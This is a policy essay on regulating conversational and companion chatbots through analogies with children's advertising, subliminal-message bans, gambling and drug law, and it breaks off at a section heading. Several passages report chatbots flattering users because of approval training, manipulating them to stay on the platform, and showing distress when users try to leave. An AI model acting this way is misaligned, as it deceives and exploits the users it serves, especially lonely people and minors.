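# Regulating conversational AI: lessons from children's advertising, subliminal messages, gambling machines and psychoactive drugs

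## Four kinds of law about influence on the mind, and why chatbots raise the same question

Conversational AI is software that holds an open-ended dialogue with a person, using a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. ChatGPT is the best-known example. People use these systems for homework and for company. Lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China have begun to write rules about what they may do to their users, but have no settled template to follow. Four older bodies of law govern products that act directly on the mind: advertising to children, subliminal messages, gambling machines and psychoactive drugs. Each now has supporters who want to apply it to chatbots.

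Advertisements, subliminal messages, slot machines and psychoactive drugs belong together because each acts on a person's attention, desire or judgement, and the seller profits when it does. Most goods serve wants they did not create, as a kettle serves someone who already wants tea. But an advertisement fails if it leaves every viewer's wants unchanged, and a casino will remove a slot machine that nobody wants to play twice. The common argument against regulation, that adults can choose for themselves, is weaker for these products because they act on the faculty that does the choosing. It still has some force, because people also choose to have a drink or to hear a speech that might change their minds.

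### The four regimes

Laws restrict advertising to children because young children often do not recognise an advertisement as an attempt to sell them something. Some jurisdictions forbid advertising aimed at children below a set age. Others allow it but limit how many minutes of it can air per hour, or forbid host selling, in which a programme's characters advertise to the children watching it. Regulators can check compliance with most of these rules by watching television broadcasts.

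A subliminal technique uses a stimulus so brief or faint that people are not aware of perceiving it, such as a brand name flashed on a cinema screen for a few thousandths of a second. Broadcasting codes in many countries forbid such techniques for audiences of every age, without requiring proof that they work. The European Union's AI Act applies a version of this ban to AI systems.

Gambling law regulates how the machine itself works. Regulators license the manufacturer and the operator, and in many places a laboratory examines the software before a machine goes into use. Among other things, the laboratory checks the return to player, the share of all money staked that the machine pays back over the long run. Some jurisdictions also limit the stake or the speed of play.

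Several laws govern psychoactive drugs. A company must show a regulator through clinical trials that a new medicine is safe and effective for a stated use, and must keep reporting harms after launch. Drugs with a high risk of abuse face further controls, up to criminal prohibition. Alcohol and tobacco, which were sold for centuries before drug regulators existed, face only age limits, taxes and warnings. Bernstein (2026) points out in *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, that information technology never had to pass a test like the one for medicines, because regulators assumed it posed no comparable risk.

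### Reasons for intervening

Five different reasons for restricting a product lie behind these regimes, and a good deal of the argument about chatbots runs them together.

Immaturity is the main reason for regulating children's advertising, because children may not yet recognize what the seller is doing or be able to resist it. This supports strong rules, but only for people below a certain age. Concealment is a reason to protect people of all ages, since nobody can discount an influence they don't know about, but it no longer applies once the influence is in plain view. Compulsion can affect people who understand the product. A gambler may know the odds and want to go home, yet keep playing, so the reason to regulate is that the design prolongs use beyond what the person intended. Danger to health requires evidence of injury, and once there is such evidence, the user's age and knowledge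 matter much less. The last reason is that buyers may be unable to judge the risk. They cannot see a drug's side effects by looking at the tablet, or a gambling machine's return to player by looking at the reels. A regulator can act for this reason without believing the product is harmful, as long as it believes that somebody with the means to check should do so.

Most regimes rest on more than one of these. Gambling law addresses both compulsion and odds the player cannot verify, and drug law also addresses danger to health. Bernstein's case against companion chatbots likewise rests on several concerns: missing guardrails, designs that create emotional dependence, damage to social skills, and the slow development of impulse control in adolescents. Each concern needs its own evidence. Proof that fourteen-year-olds are especially prone to attachment would justify an age limit, but it would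 not settle what adults may buy.

### Tools, from lightest to heaviest

1. **Disclosure.** The seller adds a label or a warning, or a notice that the user is talking to a machine. The product itself stays as it was.
2. **Limits on time or place.** Examples are caps on advertising minutes, closing hours for gambling halls and forced breaks in play.
3. **A ban on a technique.** The product stays on sale without one feature. For a chatbot the feature might be a plea to stay when the user says goodbye.
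4. **Design standards with laboratory testing.** The regulator writes a specification and an independent laboratory checks the product against it.
5. **Licensing.** The seller needs permission to trade and can lose it.
6. **Pre-market approval.** The seller must show a regulator that the product is safe before selling it at all.
7. **Recall.** Products already in use come off the market, or go back for repair.
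8. **Prohibition.** Nobody may sell the product, or nobody may sell it to a given group.

The order is rough, since a strict licence can cost a company more than a narrow recall. Fines, audits and lawsuits aren't listed separately because they can support any item on the list. The same is true of age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The largest step is probably the one to pre-market approval. For measures below that step, a regulator generally needs some account of what is wrong with a product before restricting it. From pre-market approval onward, ignorance about the product's effects counts against the seller.

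Recall and prohibition are also harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Bernstein argues that the proposed American "bans" on companion chatbots for children are really recalls, since a company could redesign its product, show that it is safe and return to the market. That description is fair only if a regulator would know what to accept as proof of safety.

### How a companion chatbot works and earns money

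A companion chatbot is conversational AI that a company designs, or a person uses, for a continuing, human-like relationship. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines it by design, as a product with a persistent character that exists for a relationship, unlike a general assistant, which answers a question before the session closes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines it by use, and includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. A law covers a handful of specialised apps if it adopts the design-based definition, but may cover every chatbot if it adopts the use-based one.

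A companion and an assistant can run on the same language model. They differ in what the company adds. To create a persona, the operator writes a character description and places it before each conversation, and the model generates replies that fit. The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so memory usually comes from separate software that saves facts and summaries from earlier chats and inserts them into the text the model receives. This is how a companion can ask about yesterday's exam. Speech synthesis supplies a voice. Bernstein also lists invented backstories and expressions of need, including distress when the user tries to leave.

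Training on user approval produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit, and can do so without anyone planning it. Companies collect judgements about which of two replies people prefer, or signals such as a thumbs-up, and adjust the model to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. People tend to like agreement, so the model learns to agree. Some developers pursue engagement deliberately. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, as explicitly optimised for it. Bernstein describes such designs as manipulation to increase time on the platform, while Knox and colleagues suggest commercial incentives and badly chosen training objectives as possible causes, which have yet to be tested. Whether flattery is planned or accidental matters under any law that depends on intent, but hardly at all under one that depends on results.

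The money comes from subscriptions, small purchases and advertising. Maoxiang, a companion app from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, shows how much small purchases can bring in. According to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包* (2026), users pay 25 yuan a month for a subscription, buy a virtual currency called "cat food" at one yuan per hundred units, and pay for further chapters of a story. One user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. Maoxiang has between one and three million users a month, compared with more than 200 million a day for ByteDance's general assistant, Doubao. Yet Maoxiang earned more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than any other generative AI app on Apple devices in China.

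Character.AI, the best-known American companion service, did much worse and filed for bankruptcy protection in autumn 2026. It still had about 12 million users at the time, Huxiu reports, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its advertising revenue had grown from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*), but computing made up 45% of its costs. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) links the company's trouble to computing costs that rise with every conversation.

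Because of those costs, sellers don't always profit from an extra minute of use, contrary to a common claim. Under a flat subscription, a long conversation costs the company money, while a renewal the next month brings money in, so the company has more incentive to build attachment than to lengthen conversations. Advertising and virtual currency bring in money with each additional session or purchase, which is closer to how a slot machine earns. Bernstein expects more companies to turn to advertising, and argues that no company can make its product less absorbing on its own, because it would lose users to the others.

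### Persuading and befriending

Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, whether honestly or dishonestly. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's capacity to weigh reasons. Some philosophers hold that the influence must be hidden, while others include open pressure such as guilt-tripping. They also disagree about whether a manipulator must intend the effect. If intent is required, a chatbot that flatters its users because of its training, without any person intending it to, is not manipulating them. A statute that forbids "manipulation" without defining it therefore leaves much for the courts to decide.

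A chatbot can persuade a stranger on one topic in a single conversation, and researchers can measure the effect by asking the person's opinion before and after. A relationship with a chatbot builds up over weeks, and its main effect may be to change where someone turns for comfort, without changing any particular belief. The worry there is emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it causes distress or displaces other relationships. Persuasion and attachment can combine, as when a trusted companion chatbot recommends a product. But a rule against deceptive sales talk would not cover a companion chatbot that promotes only further use of itself.

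A general assistant can do either job without any change to the software. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by simple pattern-matching, and he was shocked by how seriously people took it. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* retells this episode in presenting the views of the law professor Clare Huntington, who holds that it is a mistake for the law to treat AI companions only as a product, or only as a service, because users experience a relationship.

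### How many people use them

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots in autumn 2025. A year later, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) found that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. It also found that 36% of nine-year-olds had used AI, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

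Figures for companionship vary far more, mainly because the surveys ask different things.

| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Elon University, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven social or personal purposes | 27% |
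| Gallup, 2026 | Ages 15 to 22 in 16 countries | As a companion | 33% |
| JED Foundation, 2026 | US students, 9 to 17 | Schoolwork, and also company or help with distress | Nearly two-thirds |

The 4% comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The much larger Elon figure, from Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), includes people who use a chatbot to amuse themselves, as two-thirds of the group do. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to one when lonely. That is close to Pew's number, so roughly one in twenty is a reasonable estimate of how many American adults use chatbots for companionship in the narrow sense. Young people clearly do so more, but it is hard to say how much more because the survey questions are so different.

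Most of this happens on general assistants. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, so a law confined to specialised companion apps would miss most of the people it was meant to cover. Some users are strongly attached to their chatbot: 31% of the group considered it a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot. More than a third said it agreed with them too much.

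Other results suggest that chatbots don't hook everyone. Only 11% of teenage users told the Youth AI Safety Institute that they enjoy AI "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without. But averages can hide a badly affected minority, as they do in gambling. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, which found that lonelier people use AI companions more. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a JED survey of 5,500 students, which linked chatbot use during distress to worse mental health. Neither survey can show whether chatbots cause these problems or the problems lead people to chatbots.

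### Where the positions part

The right approach therefore depends largely on how strong the effects are. If chatbots persuade about as well as a decent leaflet, and most users' attachments to them are mild, regulating them like drugs looks excessive and disclosure may be enough. Stricter regulation would be easier to justify if the effects were large, or if they were severe in a small group that nobody could identify beforehand.

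People who agree about a chatbot's effects may still disagree about whether the law is regulating speech or a product. A chatbot produces words, which many legal systems protect far more strongly than the workings of a slot machine. Supporters of the gambling and drug models reply that memory, persona and training objectives are parts of a product. Which regulatory tools a legislature may use depends on the answer, especially in the United States.

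Another practical dispute is whether lighter tools such as warnings, breaks and time limits change what people do. They are inexpensive to implement and leave adults free to choose, so they are attractive if they work. If users click past them, a legislature has to choose between heavier measures and accepting the harm.

The heavier measures in turn depend on testing. A laboratory can calculate a slot machine's return to player because the machine follows fixed odds. A chatbot's replies, however, depend on the user and on months of stored conversation, and the company may replace the underlying model after the test. Unless examiners can measure sycophancy or induced dependence reliably enough to fail a product, regulators cannot enforce a design standard for chatbots and have no agreed proof to require for pre-market approval.

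## The case for protecting those who cannot yet resist: the children's advertising model

The case for restricting advertising to children rests on the principle that persuasion is fair only if the person being persuaded can recognise it. An adult who sees a cereal commercial knows that the manufacturer paid for it to sell cereal, and can discount its claims. The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright named this understanding "persuasion knowledge" in 1994. A four-year-old has almost none of it and sees the commercial as a short, cheerful film about cereal, so the manufacturer benefits from trust that an informed viewer would withhold.

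Requiring commercials to be truthful doesn't protect young children, because true statements can also exploit misplaced trust. Labeling a commercial "advertisement" does little, because the label only helps children who already understand advertising. The remaining option is to limit what advertisers may show young children, and when. This argument applies even if the product is harmless, and it doesn't extend to advertising aimed at adults.

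### What children understand at different ages

By about age five, most children can tell a commercial from a programme, though many rely on surface features, such as the commercial being shorter or funnier. They learn later that commercials are meant to persuade. In a study published in 1974, Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter interviewed American schoolboys and found that about half of the first-graders (aged six or seven) recognised this intent, compared with nearly nine in ten third-graders and almost all fifth-graders.

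The age at which children understand that advertising is meant to persuade depends a good deal on the test. In a 2002 study, Caroline Oates, Mark Blades and Barrie Gunter asked children to explain in their own words what advertising is for. None of the six-year-olds mentioned persuasion, and only about a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds did. An American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research in 2004 and recommended restricting advertising aimed at children under eight.

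Advertisements still influence older children who recognise them. In a 1988 experiment by Merrie Brucks, Gary Armstrong and Marvin Goldberg, nine- and ten-year-olds who knew about advertising tactics rarely used that knowledge against a commercial unless the researchers had prompted them to think about it beforehand. Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper reviewed the literature in 2006 and found no consistent evidence that advertising affects teenagers less than young children. They suggested that young children respond to bright colours and jingles, while teenagers respond to celebrities and arguments.

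This evidence supports a firm rule for children under about eight, because they cannot yet recognise persuasion. It supports protecting older children only on the grounds that they find persuasion hard to resist, which is also true of adults to some degree. The new chatbot laws mostly protect everyone under 18, so they have to rely on this much broader reason.

### The Federal Trade Commission's failed attempt

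The United States tried to turn the narrower reason into a rule. In 1978, after two advocacy groups petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, its staff made three proposals. The broadest would have banned all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand its selling purpose, which the staff took to mean under eight. The second would have banned television advertising for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth when the audience included many children aged 8 to 11. The third would have required companies advertising other sugary foods to those older children to pay for messages about nutrition or health.

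Broadcasters, food companies and toy makers fought the plan, and a *Washington Post* editorial accused the FTC of wanting to be a "national nanny". Congress let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980. It then barred the agency from using unfairness as a basis for rules on children's advertising, though the agency could still act against deception.

The FTC closed the proceeding in 1981. Its staff still regarded the concern as legitimate, and found that children of six and under trust commercials indiscriminately and do not understand their bias. But the only effective remedy they saw was a ban on all advertising aimed at those children, and they concluded that this was impractical because young children watched many of the same programmes as older children and adults. A rule that applied only where young children made up most of the audience would have covered almost no programmes. A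 lower threshold would have removed advertising from programmes watched mainly by older viewers.

The FTC had lost political support before its staff finished, so better technology might not have saved the rule. But the staff's practical objection was about broadcasting, which sends the same signal to everyone in the house, whereas a chatbot company can send each account something different.

### Quebec's ban and its effect

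Quebec adopted the kind of ban that the FTC abandoned. Since 1980 its Consumer Protection Act has prohibited commercial advertising directed at people under 13, with some exceptions, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban in the Irwin Toy case of 1989. To decide whether an advertisement is directed at children, a court considers what the product is for, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where it appears. A toy commercial during Saturday cartoons clearly qualifies. This test avoids a fixed threshold for the audience, but it leads to more argument about individual advertisements.

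In 2011, Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis estimated the ban's effect on fast-food purchases, using surveys of household spending from 1984 to 1992. French-speaking families in Quebec mostly watched local television, which the ban covered, while English-speaking families could watch channels from Ontario and the United States. Dhar and Baylis compared French speakers with English speakers, Quebec with Ontario, and households with children with those without. Combining the three comparisons removes any difference that comes only from language, province or having children. They found that the ban reduced the probability that an affected household bought fast food in a given week by 13%, and estimated that it cut spending by about US$88 million a year. Households that still bought fast food spent about as much on it as they would have without the ban.

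An effect of that size is worth having, but the estimate has weaknesses. All the data come from after the ban began, so there is no direct comparison of the same families before and after. The result also holds only if nothing else set French-speaking Quebec families with children apart in those years. And the estimate covers purchases, not health. Dhar and Baylis concluded that such bans can work where media markets do not overlap, but chatbot markets overlap almost completely. A teenager in Quebec can open the same app as one in Texas, unless the company or the app store enforces the local rule.

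### Characters that sell

A narrower restriction has lasted in the United States. In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission told broadcasters to keep programmes and commercials clearly separate for young viewers and to stop host selling, in which a programme's character appears in a commercial during or next to that programme. The character may still appear in commercials at other times. Host selling is restricted because children trust the character and may not notice that the story has stopped and the selling has begun.

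Dale Kunkel tested host selling in a 1988 experiment by showing children the same commercials either alongside the characters' own programme or alongside a different one. Host selling made it harder for both four- to five-year-olds and seven- to eight-year-olds to tell the commercial from the programme. It also made the commercial more persuasive to the older group, who are at about the age when children begin to understand selling. So trust in a character seems to have some persuasive effect that understanding does not remove.

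The rule against host selling is the easiest in this model to apply to chatbots. A sponsored companion chatbot would be a trusted character that sells products, and it could also address the child by name and answer objections. No commercial break would separate the advertising from the conversation. Senate bill S. 4199 includes a finding that companies could weave advertising directly into a chatbot's replies, or train the model to steer users towards certain products, and that minors would find this harder to recognise than ordinary digital advertising. In *SAFE KIDS ACT*, a summary of their Senate bill, Curtis and Schiff (2026) propose banning advertising to children through chatbots, including product placement in conversations.

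Such a ban would be stricter than the television rule. A cartoon character can lawfully sell cereal at a different hour from its programme, but a companion is always in its own programme, so the ban would always apply. It would also need to cover the app's own products that the character sells, such as the extra story chapters on Maoxiang, because a rule written only for outside sponsors would not cover them.

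Since January 2026, companies in Britain may not advertise less healthy food and drink on television between 5.30 a.m. and 9 p.m., or pay to advertise them online at any time. Small and medium-sized businesses are exempt, and a company may still promote its brand without showing such a product. Regulators can use the time of day as a rough test of who is watching television but not of who is online, so the online ban covers advertising to adults as well.

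### New York's twelve forbidden features

Legislators applying the model to chatbots have mostly restricted how the chatbots behave and paid much less attention to advertising. New York has gone furthest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It forbids operators to provide twelve "unsafe" features to users under 18. The right-hand column below gives the main concern each clause seems to address.

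| Clause | Forbidden feature | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| a | Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or feels human emotions | Mistaking it for a person |
| b | Implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Attachment |
| c | Presenting output as the chatbot's own opinions or emotional appeals | Attachment |
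| d | Flattery or sycophancy | Attachment |
| e | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Attachment |
| f | Using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Attachment |
| g | Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Mistaking it for a person |
| h | Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation | Attachment and mistaken identity |
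| i | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Dangerous content |
| j | Encouraging secrecy, isolation, or avoidance of help from professionals or suitable adults | Isolation |
| k | Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Compulsion |
| l | Sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material | Dangerous content |

None of the twelve clauses mentions advertising. Only (a), (g) and part of (h) concern a child's failure to recognise something, and in each case it is a machine rather than a sales pitch. Clause (c) would stop a chatbot from telling a child that it loves a brand of trainers. It would apparently not stop the chatbot from saying that the trainers are popular and cost $60, even if the manufacturer had paid for the remark, although general law on deceptive advertising might.

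Several clauses would restrict ordinary uses of chatbots. A history tutor that plays Julius Caesar for a class would probably break clause (a). Clause (c) applies even when a child asks for an opinion, so a chatbot might be allowed to say that the second draft of an essay is clearer but not that it prefers the second draft. Clause (f) has no exception for safety, so if a child confides suicidal thoughts, the chatbot cannot use that information in a new session the next day. That looks like a drafting mistake, or at least a lot to give up in order to weaken attachment.

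Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill ..." (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit policy group, told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier draft because it covered homework tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final law exempts customer service, internal business systems, and research or technical tools, but outward-facing tools qualify only if they cannot respond on other topics. A general assistant that helps with homework therefore remains covered.

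The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If each forbidden reply counts as a violation, penalties could add up quickly, and companies will have a strong reason to make their chatbots for children rather dull.

### California and Washington

California's law focuses more on what the company does before and after launch. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. By default, a companion chatbot must limit a child's use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Parents can change these limits, or switch off access for children under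 16. The company must also take measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support.

From 1 July 2027, a company must carry out a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each harm that the law lists. An independent auditor then examines whether the company has complied, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. According to the legislative digest published by CalMatters (2026), earlier versions would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary. Under the final version, the attorney general can request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents won't be able to compare products by reading the audits. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, as can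 certain public prosecutors.

Washington's law is closer to ordinary marketing regulation. It forbids "manipulative engagement techniques" towards minors, and National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) gives two examples: prompting a child to come back for more support, and praising them excessively. A company can check for a few named techniques more easily than for everything that "simulates companionship", but it may also find a new technique that the list omits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets individuals sue under the state's consumer protection act. Unlike New York's, it covers only systems that create a sustained, human-like relationship, and it excludes tools offered only for purposes such as education or productivity.

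These three laws are still unusual. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists eight laws enacted by 20 May 2026. It classes Washington's as protecting minors from manipulative features and Georgia's as covering some of them, while the other six deal with extreme harms. By September there were twelve laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Unlike the others, Connecticut's bars a company from offering a companion to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is *capable* of certain harmful interactions. Since a user who tries hard enough can get a language model to produce almost anything, a strict court could read that as close to a ban.

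### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. According to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the age limit of 15 applies to opening accounts independently on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. Chatbot providers instead have design duties, which apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). This is milder than the ban on chatbots for children under 15 that TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026) described before the launch.

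Article 14 contains the main duties. Providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use must assess risks before launch and avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except where safety requires it, an exception that New York's law lacks. A social network or game that contains a chatbot may not switch it on automatically or display it prominently to minors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026).

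The accounts also disagree about which companies the proposal covers. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, says the duties apply to very large online platforms, with independent audits of new products and fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue. But Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that very small and small enterprises are exempt only from monitoring risks after launch. Roeingh's wider reading is more likely to be right, because small companies would not need that exemption if the chatbot duties applied only to very large platforms.

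Roeingh's main criticism is that nobody knows where attachment ends and dependency begins. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and invite them back tomorrow, without any single message being obviously wrong. Any harm builds up over months, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also points out that warm, agreeable replies can result from how a company trains the model, and Article 14 does not expressly address training. Advertising is easier to regulate because a commercial is finished before anyone sees it.

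### Telling children from adults

All of these rules depend on knowing who is a child. They are easier to apply to chatbots than to the television of 1978, because a company can give one account a companion with a memory and a persona, and another a plain assistant. The FTC's practical obstacle largely disappears if the company can find out the user's age.

Asking users their age works badly, judging by how many nine-year-olds already use AI. The alternatives include checking an identity document, estimating age from a photograph of the user's face, and inferring it from behaviour or payment details. An operating system or app store can also pass on an age signal, which the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) defines as machine-readable information about whether a user has reached 18. Estimates from faces or behaviour don't require a document, but they are least reliable near the legal age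 limit, because 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds look and write much alike.

The laws differ in how much effort a company must make to find out whether a user is a minor. Tobey and colleagues report that most state companion laws apply their rules for minors when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This gives the provider some reason not to find out. Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, and Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit output. California goes further by requiring operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

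New York has a similar default. An operator can offer the twelve features only to users it has verified as adults. It may take a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. The operator must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and must generally delete the information immediately after the check. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare, because the law takes effect about two months after it was signed.

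Age checks therefore shift part of the burden onto adults, who must either prove their age or accept a chatbot built for children. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation told *The New York Times* that age verification "is not a silver bullet" and raises privacy concerns. The technology lobby CCIA Europe warned that the data would attract criminals. In response to such concerns, the European Commission has an app that uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that reveals to the service only whether the user is old enough. That would address much of the privacy concern, though it can't stop an older sibling from lending a phone. Australia's online safety regulator found that teenagers were getting round the country's social media ban fairly easily.

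Imperfect age checks may still be good enough for some purposes. A rule that keeps most ten-year-olds away from a persona designed to be a girlfriend does some good even if a determined 16-year-old evades it. China's ban on virtual partners for minors also depends on age checks. The FTC's staff thought in 1981 that it was impossible to separate children from the rest of the audience, but doing so now depends mostly on how much inconvenience and surveillance adults will accept.

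### Attachment, and the adults left out

A user's age alone does not show whether immaturity is the right reason to intervene. A 15-year-old who talks to an AI companion every night usually knows that it is software and that a company earns money from it. All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require a notice that the user is talking to AI, but this teenager already knows that. Teenagers can become attached to a companion even when they understand these facts, so the original argument about four-year-olds and cereal advertising does not apply to that attachment.

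The wider version of the argument is stronger. The nine- and ten-year-olds in the 1988 experiment had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. A teenager who knows that an AI companion is a product may likewise fail to act on that knowledge when the companion sends a warm reply. This is plausible, and probably the best case for protecting older children. But the advertising experiments measured responses to short commercials, so they can't establish what months of conversation do to a 15-year-old. Bernstein's argument that impulse control develops slowly in adolescents is more relevant, but it needs evidence from chatbots themselves.

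The wider version also gives no reason to stop at 18, because adults too fail to act on what they know. Yet once an operator in New York has checked that a user is an adult, S9051B permits all twelve features, including flattery and emotional appeals. Other laws still apply, including the state's earlier companion law, which requires a crisis protocol for users of any age. An age limit suits advertising because most children learn what a commercial is within a few years. People don't outgrow loneliness by a predictable age, and a lonely 50-year-old may become attached to a companion more easily than a contented 16-year-old.

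## The case for forbidding hidden influence: the subliminal message model

Age limits leave adults to protect themselves, which they can only do against influence they know about. A shopper who sees a soft drink poster can choose to ignore it, but nobody of any age can make that choice about words flashed too briefly to notice.

The argument holds even if the message doesn't work. Reading a stranger's letters wrongs the stranger even if the letters are dull. On this view, a hidden message wrongs its audience even if it changes nothing, because the sender has tried to influence people while denying them the chance to refuse. A regulator who accepts this can forbid hidden messages without measuring their effects.

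### A cinema hoax and the rules that followed

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that invisible messages in a cinema had sold popcorn. Two months later Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), a trade magazine, reported that a demonstration in New York had flashed a Coca-Cola symbol for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds. The message "eat popcorn" had supposedly raised sales in the lobby by 57.5%. About 20 members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator. Some citizens feared that foreign powers could use the technique for brainwashing. Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine quotes a contemporary editorial by Norman Cousins, who asked why a device that could sell popcorn could not also sell politicians.

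Vicary's popcorn figure is unreliable. Other researchers could not reproduce the result, and Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that Vicary called the experiment "a gimmick" five years later. Ornes (2008), in *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, gives a milder version of the 1962 admission, that the data were "too small to be meaningful". Many later accounts say that Vicary confessed to inventing the figures, and some critics doubted that the experiment had taken place.

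The American networks and the National Association of Broadcasters had banned the technique in June 1958, well before the admission, but Congress never did. According to *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history by the 4A's, the advertising agencies' trade association, congressmen and FCC officials attended a demonstration and seemed satisfied because they saw nothing, as promised.

The FCC acted only after a real case. Before Christmas 1973, several television stations ran a commercial for a toy called Husker-Du with the words "Get it" hidden in it. The company blamed an "exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house, according to Schiller's *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from 1982-83. The FCC issued a public notice on 24 January 1974, and FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows that federal regulations still referred to it in 2025. The FCC's manual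 for viewers, *How to Get the Most Service from Your Local Station*, says that subliminal material is contrary to a station's duty to serve the public "regardless of whether it is effective", because its makers designed it to deceive. The FCC has power over the station, which needs a licence, but not over the advertiser.

Britain put its ban into statute in the 1960s. The current version, in the Communications Act 2003, forbids broadcasters from using techniques that could influence people's minds without their being "aware, or fully aware" of what has occurred. Read literally, that wording could cover a recommendation that viewers hear clearly but don't know someone has paid for. The European Community's 1989 television directive banned subliminal techniques in advertising and, in the same article, surreptitious advertising, such as a paid mention presented as the programme's own. The directive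 that replaced it keeps both bans.

### What the experiments found

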